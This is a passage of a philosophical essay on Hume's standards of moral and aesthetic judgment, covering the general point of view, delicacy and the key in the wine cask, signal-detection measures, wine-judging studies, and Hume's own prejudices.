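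Neither position explains why a person takes up the viewpoint at all, which is Korsgaard's question. Hume answers that we do it to avoid contradictions in our moral judgments. Korsgaard objects that, on his theory, we make no moral judgments until we have taken up the viewpoint, so beforehand there is nothing to contradict. Sayre-McCord agrees, since two people cannot contradict each other about whether a man is virtuous until they share a meaning for "virtuous". He thinks people come into conflict before then because they want different things. My sympathy for my child may lead me to object to something you do to him out of sympathy for your own child, though neither of us is being selfish. We need a shared viewpoint to deal with such conflicts.

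Korsgaard argues instead that we take up the general point of view to see people as agents with characters, and therefore as possible objects of love. She takes approval to be a calm form of love that is directed at a person's character and sets a standard for other kinds of love. Character is a cause of what people do, and she argues that we construct it from the general point of view.

Perhaps a debtor who thinks of his creditor only as a man to avoid has not yet seen him as a person with a character. Korsgaard's account gives the debtor a reason to reconsider him even if the two men have no dispute to settle. It also explains why people judge the dead. It explains less persuasively how the practice began, because parents love their children long before they form an impartial view of their characters. The account also matters more to someone who wants to love people than to someone who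 only wants to know whom to trust.

### Humanity and conversation

In his later *Enquiry*, Hume leaves the narrow circle out of his account of the common point of view, although he remarks in a footnote that we judge a statesman by what he does for his own country. At EPM 9.6, a man who calls someone vicious has to "depart from his private and particular situation" and choose a point of view he shares with others, which he does by appealing to "the principle of humanity". Ambition sets people against each other, since one man's success may be another's defeat. But "the humanity of one man is the humanity of every one", Hume says, and the same things arouse it in all of us. He admits that humanity is often weaker than vanity or ambition, but he thinks it alone can be the foundation of morals because everyone has some of it.

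Commentators disagree about what Hume means by "humanity". Kate Abramson takes it to be the extensive sympathy of the *Treatise*, and Remy Debes takes it to be benevolence. Ben-Moshe objects that neither is the same in everyone, since sympathy varies with distance and some people are much more benevolent than others. Chamberlain identifies humanity with the automatic sympathy that makes us esteem the generous prisoner. That would make humanity uniform, but only if he is right that distance does not affect approbation.

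Hume may not need everyone's humanity to be equally strong. If a spectator gives everyone the same weight, the size of that weight does not affect the ranking, as with the servant and Brutus. People with different amounts of humanity can therefore agree about who is better.

People whose humanity gives different weights to the same interests will sometimes disagree. Suppose that an innkeeper's loyalty to his town does 3 units of good to the townspeople and 2 units of harm to travellers. Someone who cares equally about both groups approves of it, since 3 − 2 = 1. Someone who cares twice as much about travellers disapproves, since 3 − 4 = −1. Hume needs everyone's humanity to give different people the same relative weight, and EPM 9.6 contains no argument that it does.

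Conversation might bring people closer to agreement. Hume says at EPM 5.42 that the more we converse with mankind, the more familiar we become with general preferences and distinctions. Jacqueline Taylor concludes in a 2002 article that the *Enquiry* replaces the circle with conversation and argument. On her reading, evaluators draw on their own experience of human character and together build the point of view from which they judge. The two people who disagree about the innkeeper should therefore tell each other what they know of townspeople and travellers. EPM 1.9 supports her reading, since Hume says there that argument and reflection can often correct "a false relish".

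Taylor also relies on Hume's remark that "the intercourse of sentiments" makes us form a general standard (EPM 5.42). Ben-Moshe thinks this could mean either that people make the standard by talking or that they need it in order to talk. On the second reading, conversation makes us form a standard only as a means to conversation, just as my wish for ice cream makes me walk to the ice-cream parlour only as a means to the ice cream. He thinks Hume's surrounding remarks support this reading.

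It also matters whether a community's agreement makes a trait a virtue or is only the community's best way of finding out whether it is one. If agreement makes it a virtue, a town that talks itself into admiring a brutal magistrate cannot be mistaken about him. Otherwise the town can be mistaken, but we have to explain what it is mistaken about. Ben-Moshe prefers to treat conversation as a way of approximating ideal conditions, and adds that we then need to know who is fit to take part and when the conversation has succeeded.

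### Sympathise first, then compare notes

Ben-Moshe proposes a two-stage standard, which he models partly on the joint verdict in "Of the Standard of Taste". In the first stage, a spectator sympathises with at least some people in at least some of the circles of the person he is judging. This gives him some knowledge of how her traits affect people and makes his reactions calmer and less partial. Almost anyone can do this, so Ben-Moshe's spectators, unlike Hume's qualified judges, are not rare.

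In the second stage, spectators pool their knowledge and compare their reactions. Suppose three of them are judging a headmistress. One has sympathised with her pupils, who are afraid of her; another with her teachers, who feel that she protects them; and the third with her elderly father, whom she visits every day. Each is right about what he has seen, but has seen only part of her character. When they compare reactions, the one who knows the pupils may find that he is much angrier than the others, and remember that he was unhappy at school himself.

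Ben-Moshe's spectators aim at full and unbiased knowledge of how a person's traits affect the interests and pleasures of everyone in her circles. He says that if they achieved this, their verdict would settle whether she was virtuous. So he has an ideal observer, but a modest one. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, whereas Ben-Moshe's spectators need to know only about the people she deals with and to react to them without bias.

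David Enoch asks why anyone who denies that moral facts exist independently of our responses should care about ideal conditions. We measure a table in good light because it has a length that good light helps us find. If a trait has no virtue apart from our responses to it, it is unclear what better conditions would help us find. Ben-Moshe answers that we already criticise our own verdicts when we notice that we knew too little or were biased, and that we try to learn more and compare ourselves with other people. The ideal is where this practice would lead if we could complete it.

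That is a good reason to idealise. But Ben-Moshe concedes that he is reconstructing Hume, because people in the *Enquiry* reason together mainly to establish general standards, not to judge particular people. Comparing reactions also reveals a bias only if some of the spectators don't share it. If the headmistress is a Catholic and all three spectators despise Catholics, they may pool everything they know and never notice their bias. They would still fall short of Ben-Moshe's ideal, but they would have no way of telling.

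### Comparing the readings

| Reading | Can people use the standard? | Can they use it to show that a whole community is wrong? | Does it explain agreement? | Does it give a reason to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Only by estimating his reactions | Yes, in principle | Poorly, because estimates differ | Unclear why his reactions should bind us |
| Sayre-McCord's shared solution | Yes, for people whose conduct is familiar | Yes, where its verdicts break its own standard | Yes | Yes, for people who have disputes to settle |
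| Cohon's explanation | Yes | With difficulty | Yes, this is its purpose | Only to avoid practical trouble |
| Taylor's conversation | Yes | Not if agreement makes a trait a virtue | Yes, as the result of talk | Yes, for people who take part |
| Ben-Moshe's two stages | The first stage, yes; the ideal, only roughly | Yes, if someone can detect the bias | Fully only if spectators reach the ideal | Yes, for people who know they make mistakes |

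Cohon gives an example of how hard it is to show that a whole community is wrong. Most people in Hume's day found homosexuality disagreeable. A spectator who sympathised with them would share their displeasure, so Cohon thinks Hume has to count homosexuality as a vice. Swanton replies that the displeasure has no authority if it comes from prejudice, superstition or a careless use of evidence. Similarly, she argues that everyone can be mistaken about whether a trait tends to be useful, even if they are not to blame for the mistake.

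Her reply covers feelings that depend on bad reasoning, but some people may feel disgust without any false belief to support it, and Hume says the understanding cannot condemn such a feeling. An ideal observer would not necessarily do better. Firth's observer knows all the facts, but knowledge alone does not guarantee that he feels no disgust. Kawall suggests making the observer virtuous, and so presumably compassionate, but acknowledges that we would then need an independent account of the virtues. Hume could not supply one, because he explains virtue by the spectator's approval.

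At the end of the *Treatise*, Hume says that on his system "not only virtue must be approv'd of, but also the sense of virtue" (T 3.3.6.3). Sayre-McCord takes this to mean that a moral standard has to pass its own test. After condemning a man from the general point of view, we can ask whether we approve of the habit of condemning men like him. The habit harms people, including the sons and neighbours of those who have it, and the misery it causes is probably far greater than anyone's distaste. A spectator who sympathised with everyone harmed might well disapprove of the habit, and would then have a reason, drawn from his own standard, to distrust his first verdict.

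Sayre-McCord notes that we could then ask whether we approve of this second reaction, and so on without end. He thinks nobody has to take every step, but a good standard would pass at each step we did take. Passing would not prove the standard right. Ben-Moshe is more doubtful, because people may be as biased when they reflect on their habits as when they formed them. Someone who felt nothing for the condemned man would probably be content with the habit too.

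The convention reading gives people a reason to have a common standard, but a person may still wonder why he should follow it when breaking it would benefit him. Gill reports a helpful comparison from Blackburn. An umpire knows that the rules exist to make the sport more competitive, yet he will make a correct call that ruins a close match. He doesn't ask at each call whether the rules are serving their purpose. Most people use words like "honest" and "cruel" in much the same way.

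The "sensible knave" of EPM 9.22 keeps the rules of justice in general and breaks them whenever he can profit safely. He can take up the common point of view as well as anyone, and may even admit that from there his conduct looks vicious. He does not dispute the standard, which is useful to him as long as other people live by it. Gill thinks that Hume can appeal only to the knave's own interest. Gill suggests telling the knave about Robert Carre, the favourite of James I, whose successful knavery left him more miserable than if he had stayed honest.

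## Delicacy and the key in the wine barrel

A knave can take up the common point of view and ignore what he sees from it. Other people take it up in good faith but judge badly because they miss something. Hume deals with this failing in "Of the Standard of Taste", where delicacy is the first quality he discusses in a judge, before practice, comparison, good sense and freedom from prejudice. He says everyone claims to have delicacy (ST 14), so he uses a story about wine to define it.

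Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, boasts to another squire that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once judged a large cask of old wine with a high reputation. One tasted it, thought it over and called it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also called it good, but noticed a taste of iron. People laughed at them both. When someone emptied the cask, there was an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it (ST 15).

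Hume changed the story he took from *Don Quixote*. In Cervantes's version (John Ormsby's translation, Project Gutenberg), one kinsman tries the wine with the tip of his tongue and the other only smells it. They report iron and leather, and the owner insists that the cask is clean. Nobody laughs at them, and neither man says whether the wine is good. The key confirms what they said was in the wine. Hume's tasters also judge how good the wine is, and it is harder to see how a key could confirm that.

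### Faint ingredients in a mixture

Hume calls a taste delicate when the organs are "so fine, as to allow nothing to escape them" and also exact enough to perceive every ingredient in a composition (ST 16). A delicate taster must therefore detect faint flavours and tell them apart when they are mixed. Hume adds that a "good palate is not tried by strong flavours" (ST 17). Anyone could taste leather in water that a boot had soaked in, for example. By this definition neither kinsman had perfect delicacy, since each missed what the other noticed.

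Hume also expects the delicate person to feel something. If faint qualities cause someone no "sensible delight or uneasiness", we deny that he has delicacy (ST 16). But a taster might notice the leather without minding it. This may be partly why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* finds it unclear what delicacy is.

### Convincing a poor critic

In Hume's comparison, the key stands for the general rules of art. These are principles a critic could write down, unlike the general rules that make a man tremble in an iron cage, which are habits of mind. People learn the rules of art by observing what pleases or displeases when it appears "singly and in a high degree" (ST 16). The kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to prove this to the bystanders. Likewise, some readers would have better taste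 than others even if nobody had ever stated a rule, but it would be harder to silence a bad critic.

Hume never gives a clear example of such a rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It reports that Timothy Costelloe has extracted a few from Hume's remarks on poetry, including the principle that simplicity is better than excessive ornament. Suppose a reader admires an ornate sermon and sees nothing wrong with it. Hume's procedure at ST 16 would go like this:

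1. State the principle that too much ornament spoils a piece of writing.
2. Show the reader examples that he admits are spoilt in this way, such as a letter in which every noun has three adjectives and which makes him laugh.
3. Show him that the sermon has the same fault, spread more thinly over long paragraphs.

Hume says the reader must then conclude that the fault lies in himself. The procedure is persuasive because it relies on the reader's own reactions, without requiring him to defer to a better critic. If he has laughed at the letter, he can't easily say that he has no objection to ornament.

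He may still enjoy the sermon. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about wine. Someone who knows the rule that a taste of iron or leather makes a good wine less pleasant can predict how the wine will probably affect drinkers, but knowing the rule will not make him feel the effect. He is like the employer who believes Brutus is the better man but feels more for his servant.

A stubborn reader could also question the last step, because a rule drawn from strong, isolated cases may fail for weak, mixed ones. A spoonful of salt is disgusting, but a pinch improves caramel, and a little ornament might improve a sermon. Hume can hardly rule this out, because he says of the Italian poet Ariosto that if his supposed faults gave pleasure, they could not be faults, however unexpected the pleasure (ST 9). Hume thinks Ariosto's clear, forceful expression and natural pictures of the passions please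 us in spite of his improbable fictions and interrupted stories. To check this, we would have to compare the poem with a version that told its stories without interruption, and ask readers able to feel the difference which one pleased them more. The rule would then rest on the judgment of delicate readers, even though it was meant to help us identify them.

### What the key does not prove

The key proves that there was iron and leather in the cask. It also makes it unlikely that the kinsmen were guessing, since they named two odd flavours and the cask held a source for each. It does not prove that the iron and leather made the wine worse. One of the mockers could admit that he had missed the leather and still say that he likes wine that way.

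Flavours from a cask are not always faults. Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, asked 29 wine experts in New Zealand to describe the smell of a Chardonnay fermented in small oak barrels. Ten chose "oak" or "oaky", the most common description. Winemakers use such barrels partly to get that flavour. So learning that a taste came from the container does not settle whether it is a merit.

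To show that the wine is worse, Hume needs evidence that people dislike leather in wine, as well as evidence that it is there. His rules of art are supposed to supply the evidence of dislike, but he compares them to the key, which shows only what was in the cask. The gap is easy to miss because nobody in the story disputes that leather spoils wine. The mockers doubt only that the kinsmen can taste it. If the mockers had tasted the leather and liked it, emptying the cask would not have settled the disagreement.

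### Facts that come to light later

The moral counterpart of the key would be a fact about harm or motive that someone discovers after people have judged. In *Of Benevolence*, section 2 of the moral *Enquiry*, Hume says that the surest way to decide a dispute about duty is to find out "the true interests of mankind". When experience corrects a false opinion about them, "we retract our first sentiment" (EPM 2.17). People naturally praise giving money to beggars because it seems to relieve distress, but they think less of it when they see that it encourages idleness (EPM 2.18). They stop praising a generous prince when they realize that he is giving honest people's bread to idle courtiers (EPM 2.20). New facts can also remove blame. Moralists blamed luxury for corruption and civil war, until other writers argued that it promotes industry and the arts (EPM 2.21).

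Motives can come to light in the same way. Hume writes in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* that if we blame a man for neglecting a duty and then learn that he had the right motive but something we didn't know about stopped him, "we retract our blame" (T 3.2.1.3). For example, a father who missed his daughter's wedding may turn out to have been unconscious in hospital.

The key confirmed what two people had already tasted in the wine. In Hume's moral examples, people in general feel one way until they learn the facts, so they need information more than delicacy. A closer parallel would be a host who is generous to a poor friend but humiliates him at dinner. One guest notices how often the friend has to say thank you, and the others call her oversensitive. Years later, somebody finds letters in which the friend wrote that he dreaded those dinners, which shows that she had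 noticed a pain the others missed.

The letters probably settle more than the key does. Hume's spectator disapproves of a trait because he shares the pain it causes, so a guest who learns about the friend's misery has some reason to change his feeling about the host, while a drinker who learns about the leather has no similar reason to start disliking the taste. But the letters do not show whether the host meant to humiliate his friend. The guests would have to infer that from his conduct on other occasions.

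### Hits and false alarms

Even as a test of tasting, one key is not enough. It shows that the kinsmen were right about a cask with leather in it, but not what they would have said about a clean one. They would have been right about this cask even if they complained of leather in every wine.

Psychologists deal with this problem by measuring two rates. A taster's hit rate is the share of samples containing leather in which he reports it, and his false-alarm rate is the share of clean samples in which he reports it anyway. His ability to discriminate, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is:

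d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. 80% of the area lies to the left of a point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so z(80%) is 0.84, and by symmetry z(20%) is −0.84. A taster with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d' of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7.

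| Taster | Reports leather when it is there | Reports leather when it is not | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 |
| Eager | 95% | 50% | 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 |
| Nearly always says leather | 99% | 99% | 2.33 − 2.33 = 0 |

The cautious taster misses half of the leather, and the eager one reports it in half of the clean glasses, but they are equally good at telling the two kinds of glass apart. They differ in how readily they report leather. A man who reports leather every time has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so he scores zero. (The table uses 99% because z is infinite at 100%.) In one sense he meets Hume's description perfectly, since he never misses leather.

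So Hume's definition should also require that a delicate judge not report what isn't there. This matters at least as much in morals. A cynic who sees a selfish motive behind every kindness will catch every hypocrite he meets, and a language model that flagged every story as cruel would catch all the cruel ones, but neither would be a delicate judge. To tell whether the dinner guest is perceptive, we also need to know what she says about hosts whose friends enjoy their company.

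### Testing real tasters

Hume's test of picking out small ingredients in a mixture is very hard. *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) cites work by Livermore and Laing in which experts and trained participants identified single smells almost perfectly but could pick out no more than three or four in a mixture. The paper also reports its own trials, in which people who smelled a wine without seeing it could say whether it was red or white about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the mistakes were equally common in both directions, that accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 1.05.

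Their best-known experiment tested whether colour affects what tasters report smelling. The participants were 54 undergraduates studying winemaking at the University of Bordeaux, although people sometimes describe them as experts. In the first session, each student smelled and tasted a white Bordeaux and a red one, listed words for their smells, and marked which wine had each smell more strongly. A week later they repeated the comparison with their own lists, but both glasses held the white wine, one of them dyed red. The students mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the red, such as blackcurrant and cherry, rather than those they had used for the white.

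The experiment shows that tasters rely on colour when they can't decide by smell, but it is weaker evidence that they trust colour over a clear smell. For each word, the students had to choose the glass in which the smell was stronger. If neither glass smelled of blackcurrant, they had little to go on except colour.

The dye may also have had a slight smell of its own. To check this, 50 other people each tried six times to pick the odd one out of three opaque glasses, when the only difference between the wines was the dye. They succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts, and guessing would give about 100. Morrot and colleagues conclude that the dye had no odour, but guessing alone would produce a score of 120 or more only about once in a hundred such experiments. We would expect 120 if people noticed a difference in one attempt out of ten and guessed in the rest, which is probably too small an effect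 to explain the main result.

Parr and colleagues used a better design. Their 29 experts, who included winemakers, wine judges and critics, each chose two words for the smell of the Chardonnay and two for a Pinot Noir, a red wine. They then rated 16 samples on each of the four words, from "absent" to "extreme", so they could report that a smell was missing. Some samples were Chardonnay dyed red. The experts smelled every wine in both clear and opaque glasses. Any smell from the dye would be present in both, so a difference in ratings between them had to come from seeing the colour.

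The experts could still discriminate the dyed white wine, but more accurately in opaque glasses, where they could not see that it was red. In clear glasses they rated it lower on their white-wine words. Parr and colleagues suggest that the colour calls up a memory of a typical red wine, and that the expert then "perceives" smells that are not there, a false alarm caused by the expert's knowledge. When 23 social drinkers did the same task, seeing the colour made no such difference to their ratings. But they found the task extremely difficult, and their other errors may have hidden a small effect of colour.

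Wine competitions test more than delicacy, because a medal reflects how much a judge likes a wine as well as what he notices in it. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, studied between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines in one sitting, including sets of three samples from the same bottle. About 10% of judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so they may be more reliable at finding faults, as Sancho's kinsmen did.

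A defender of Hume could object to the conditions. Hume says that testing a beauty requires "a perfect serenity of mind" and proper attention to the object, and that the least disturbance can spoil the result (ST 10). Someone scoring 30 wines in one sitting probably has neither. But this defence is limited, since people who consult judges usually have to rely on hurried verdicts.

Consistency alone is also a poor test, because a judge who gave every wine a silver medal would repeat his scores perfectly. Hodgson's later paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (2009), therefore uses weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Hodgson suggested 0.7 as the minimum for an expert, and fewer than 30% of the judges in his own earlier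 study and one by Gawel and Godden reached it.

Judges at different competitions disagree even more. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, quotes a study of 13 American competitions, where 2,440 wines entered more than three. Of these wines, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of the gold medallists won nothing in another competition. Luck could explain much of this. If competitions gave gold medals at random to 15% of their entries, a wine that entered four would have a 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48% chance of winning at least one.

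Hume expected good judges to be rare, so none of this refutes him, but it does make them harder to find. An organiser who wanted to keep only the most consistent tenth of the judges would have to test them repeatedly, because someone who chose at random between gold, silver, bronze and no medal would give three samples of the same wine the same result one time in 16.

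## Practice, comparison, good sense and freedom from prejudice

A wine judge who gives the same bottle a bronze and then a gold may need practice more than a finer palate. Hume thinks that people naturally differ in delicacy, but that nothing improves it more than practice (ST 18). He also wants a judge to make comparisons, have good sense and be free from prejudice. Hume explains these qualities mostly through painting and literature, so we have to work out what they would mean for judging people.

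### Practice

Hume says that someone looking at a kind of object for the first time has an "obscure and confused" feeling about it (ST 18). At most he can say, hesitantly, that the whole thing is beautiful or ugly. With experience he notices the merits and defects of each part and gives each the praise or blame it deserves. Hume later adds that a critic without practice gives his verdict with "confusion and hesitation" (ST 23).

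Practice also means going back to the same object. Hume thinks a critic should read any important work more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" spoils the first reading (ST 19). He adds that some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Similarly, a new colleague who flatters everybody may delight an office for a month, though someone who has worked with many flatterers will probably enjoy him less from the start. A practised judge of character would need to have known many people and to have observed the person in question for a long time.

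Hume doesn't consider that practice can dull a feeling. A prison officer who has watched hundreds of humiliations may notice them more exactly than a visitor does and mind them less. In ST 18, Hume assumes that discernment and feeling improve together. That is plausible for painting, since people who stop enjoying pictures can stop looking at them, but the officer's job involves seeing humiliations even after they have become less upsetting.

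### Comparison

Hume writes that "by comparison alone we fix the epithets of praise or blame" (ST 20). Even the coarsest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject. These are real merits, but a person who has seen nothing better cannot tell how small they are. Without comparison, a critic admires "the most frivolous beauties", which Hume thinks we should call defects (ST 23).

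A farmhand whose previous masters all beat him may call his new master generous for paying his wages on time. Paying on time is a merit, but anyone who has known better masters will see that it falls well short of generosity. Hume would correct such judgments with a wide range of examples, and he wants critics to know works "admired in different ages and nations".

Comparison has a drawback, though, because it makes a judge's scale depend on the best example he knows. Hume says we naturally suppose that the most finished object we know has reached the pinnacle of perfection. If only one of two judges has lived with a saint, they may give different verdicts on a decent, slightly selfish neighbour, even though they agree about everything the neighbour has done.

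### Good sense

Hume says at ST 22 that reason, if not an essential part of taste, is at least necessary for it. A critic needs good sense to keep his own prejudices in check, to hold all the parts of a work in mind and see whether they are consistent, and to judge whether the work achieves its purpose, which is to persuade in a speech and to instruct in a history. Even a tragedy calls for reasoning, because its characters must think and act as people like them would. A critic without good sense misses "the beauties of design and reasoning", which Hume ranks highest (ST 23).

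Characters also have parts. In section 9 of the moral *Enquiry*, Hume imagines four people discussing Cleanthes, who has just married (EPM 9.2). They praise his fairness, his hard work at the law, his wit in company and his calm in misfortune. One of them, who has met him only at a party, is surprised to hear him called a man of business. Hume puts their reports together and concludes that Cleanthes has every kind of merit. It takes good sense to combine the reports, and more to notice when they do not fit together. If a fifth guest mentioned that Cleanthes gambles heavily, the others would have to ask whether his calm is greatness of mind or indifference to his family's losses.

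### Taking the right position

To be free from prejudice, a critic has to take up the position from which the work is meant to be seen. An orator, for example, speaks to a particular audience and has to allow for its interests and passions, and even for its unreasonable dislike of him (ST 21). A critic from another age or country must imagine himself in that audience before he judges the speech. When a work addresses the public, a critic who is the author's friend or enemy must consider himself "as a man in general" and forget, if he can, his own circumstances. A prejudiced critic keeps to his own point of view, and this perverts his sentiments (ST 23).

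Hume's advice to a critic who is the author's friend is almost the same as his advice to a moral spectator, who also has to set his private interest aside. The orator's case is different, because the speech determines which point of view the critic should take, and that may be the view of people with ugly prejudices. Suppose a demagogue talks a crowd into burning down a neighbour's house. To judge his oratory, the critic has to imagine himself in the crowd and feel how skilfully the speaker plays on its fears. To judge his character, the critic has to think of the neighbour, who also has dealings with him, because from the crowd's position he would end up admiring the man.

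### The monkish virtues

Hume's best-known charge of moral prejudice is against admirers of the "monkish virtues", which include celibacy, fasting, self-denial, humility, silence and solitude. At EPM 9.3 he says that men of sense everywhere reject them because they do not advance a man's fortune, make him more valuable to society, make him better company or help him enjoy himself. They therefore lack all four of Hume's sources of approval. He thinks they also "harden the heart" and "sour the temper", which makes them vices, and that people admire them only under the influence of "superstition and false religion".

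Much of this dispute is about facts. A believer who fasts to save his soul thinks fasting is extremely useful to himself. If fasting brings no such salvation, he is mistaken in the same way as someone who praises giving to beggars without knowing its effects. But whether such practices do harm is also a factual question, and Hume offers no evidence here that they do. If silence makes a monk contented and gentle, it is agreeable to him and to the people around him, so it is a virtue by Hume's own criteria.

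Hume adds that a gloomy enthusiast would not be admitted into company "except by those who are as delirious and dismal as himself". But a monk lives with other monks, and their approval counts in his favour, just as the pleasure of the planter's friends counted in the planter's. Hume can fairly discount the monks' approval as prejudiced only if he has evidence of prejudice other than the fact that they approve of monks.

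Commentators have doubted whether Hume's theory supports his condemnation of the monkish virtues. *Hume on Monkish Virtues* (Davie 1999) questions whether the condemnation is fully consistent with his philosophy. *Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"* discusses Lottenbach's objection that the theory supports the champions of these virtues just as well, and a reply by a Professor King, who thinks the theory does support Hume's verdict if we read it against the morality of "common life". King's reply needs a way to decide whose life counts as common. Many ordinary people in Catholic Europe honoured monks, so Hume would have to show that their reasons were bad, and for that he would have to return to the facts about what monastic life does to people.

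### Hume's own prejudices

Hume broke his own rules in the paragraph on comparison, just before the one on prejudice, where he says that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with the highest admiration (ST 20). In his defence, he mentions European peasants too, and he means that anyone without better examples would react this way. But he assumes that an Indian has no better examples, and he mentions nothing that Indians have made. By his own account, a man who has had no opportunity to compare is "totally unqualified" to give an opinion.

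A footnote to his essay "Of National Characters" is far worse. *Hume's Revised Racism Revisited* (Garrett, 2000) dates the footnote to the 1753–54 edition of his essays. In that version, Hume suspected all non-white peoples of being "naturally inferior to the whites". The posthumous 1777 edition limits the claim to Black people. Hume had heard of a learned Black man in Jamaica, probably the poet Francis Williams, and supposed that people admired him for "slender accomplishments, like a parrot".

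Qu (2025), in *Hume's Cultural Bigotry*, points out that Hume offers no evidence against the report of Williams's learning. The footnote also conflicts with the rest of the essay, which explains the characters of nations by their government, circumstances and habits of imitation. By adding race as a separate cause, Hume breaks his own rule against multiplying causes without need. He also contradicts the essay's opening page, where he writes that the vulgar apply a national character to every individual, but "Men of sense condemn these undistinguishing judgments" (Econlib, *Of National Characters*). He treated Williams much as the prejudiced people in the *Treatise* treat the witty Irishman, and he doesn't mention having read any of Williams's work.

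The main text of the essay contains prejudice as well. Hume associates Jews with fraud and modern Greeks with cowardice, and he blames their customs, not their nature. Qu thinks this is also bad reasoning from experience, but that it violates fewer of Hume's principles than the footnote does and is therefore harder for a follower of Hume to detect. Someone could check that his theory was simple and that he allowed for exceptions, and still believe that Jews are usually dishonest.

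None of this refutes the criterion, since the criterion is what condemns him. But it shows that a person can understand prejudice very well and still be prejudiced. Hume's description helps to explain why. A prejudiced man keeps to his "natural position", and from there his feelings seem to him to be just what the object deserves. His confidence doesn't show that he is right, and Hume says that people who are "most sure and arrogant" are commonly the most mistaken (EPM 9.13).

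Hume says at EPM 9.11 that we have to "prop our tottering judgment" on the approval of other people. This works best when those people are in a different position from ours. The Scottish philosopher James Beattie attacked the footnote, and John Immerwahr thinks Hume narrowed it in response, though Garrett thinks other writers have accepted this too readily. If Immerwahr is right, criticism led Hume to withdraw part of his claim but not his remark about the parrot.

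So probably nobody can certify that he is free from prejudice in general, but a person can look for particular prejudices. A teacher who suspects that she favours certain pupils can mark essays with the names removed and see whether the marks change. This finds only the prejudices she has thought to look for.

### How to recognise a good judge

Hume asks at ST 24 where to find qualified critics and how to distinguish them from pretenders, and admits that these questions are "embarrassing". Commentators have also accused him of arguing in a circle. If good works are the ones that good judges approve, and good judges are the ones who approve good works, we cannot identify either without first identifying the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brown (1938) and Noxon (1961) for this objection.

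Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that we can recognise some of the marks without referring to art. A person can show good sense in running a business and delicacy in tasting wine, so we can see that he has these qualities without knowing which poems are good.

Practice and comparison are harder to separate from art, because a critic must have practised on something. At ST 20 Hume wants a judge who is "conversant in the highest excellence of the kind", and we cannot check that without knowing which works are excellent. But his other phrase, works "admired in different ages and nations", avoids this difficulty, because there is a record of which works people have admired.

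The circularity is worse in morals, because some of the marks of a good judge are themselves virtues. If we choose a judge because he is fair to his enemies, we have already made a moral judgment about him. But we can often restate the test in neutral terms, by asking whether his opinion of an act changes when he learns that an enemy did it. Someone with no views about fairness could find out the answer.

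According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many later commentators follow Kivy in thinking that the real problem is a regress. To apply the five marks, we have to decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough and whether he has made the right comparisons. Those are also questions of value, and we seem to need further judges to settle them.

Hume replies that these are "questions of fact, not of sentiment" (ST 25). He says people may disagree about whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice, but they can argue about it as they argue about other facts, and should be patient with those who differ. He thinks everyone agrees that these qualities are valuable. This answers the circle well but the regress only in part, because no fact settles how much delicacy is enough. Often we need only to know which of two judges is better. That is easy if one has more of every mark, but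 hard if one is practised but prejudiced and the other is fair but new to the subject, and Hume does not explain how to weigh one mark against another.

Hume is more optimistic at ST 27, where he says that men of delicate taste are "easily to be distinguished in society" by their sound understanding and superior faculties. But when people in Jamaica thought they had identified such a man, he dismissed their report.

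### Does practice improve moral judgment?

If practice makes better judges, people who study moral problems for a living should be harder to mislead than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups with pairs of moral stories. One pair includes Switch, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people and a bystander can flip a switch to send it onto a side-track, where it will kill one, and Push, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path.

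The order of the stories affected every group about equally. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two acts equally good or bad if they read Push first, compared with 54% if they read Switch first. For academics in other fields, the figures were 71% and 55%. If these results are typical, the order determined the answers of at least 19 philosophers in every 100. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn flipping the switch too, but people who have just accepted flipping the switch do not usually accept pushing.

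Philosophers often defend treating the cases differently by the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side-effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, but only 46% after reading Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of stories, about moral luck, to sway people in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among ethicists with doctorates, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel concludes that the philosophers were using their skill to find principles that fitted judgments they had already made.

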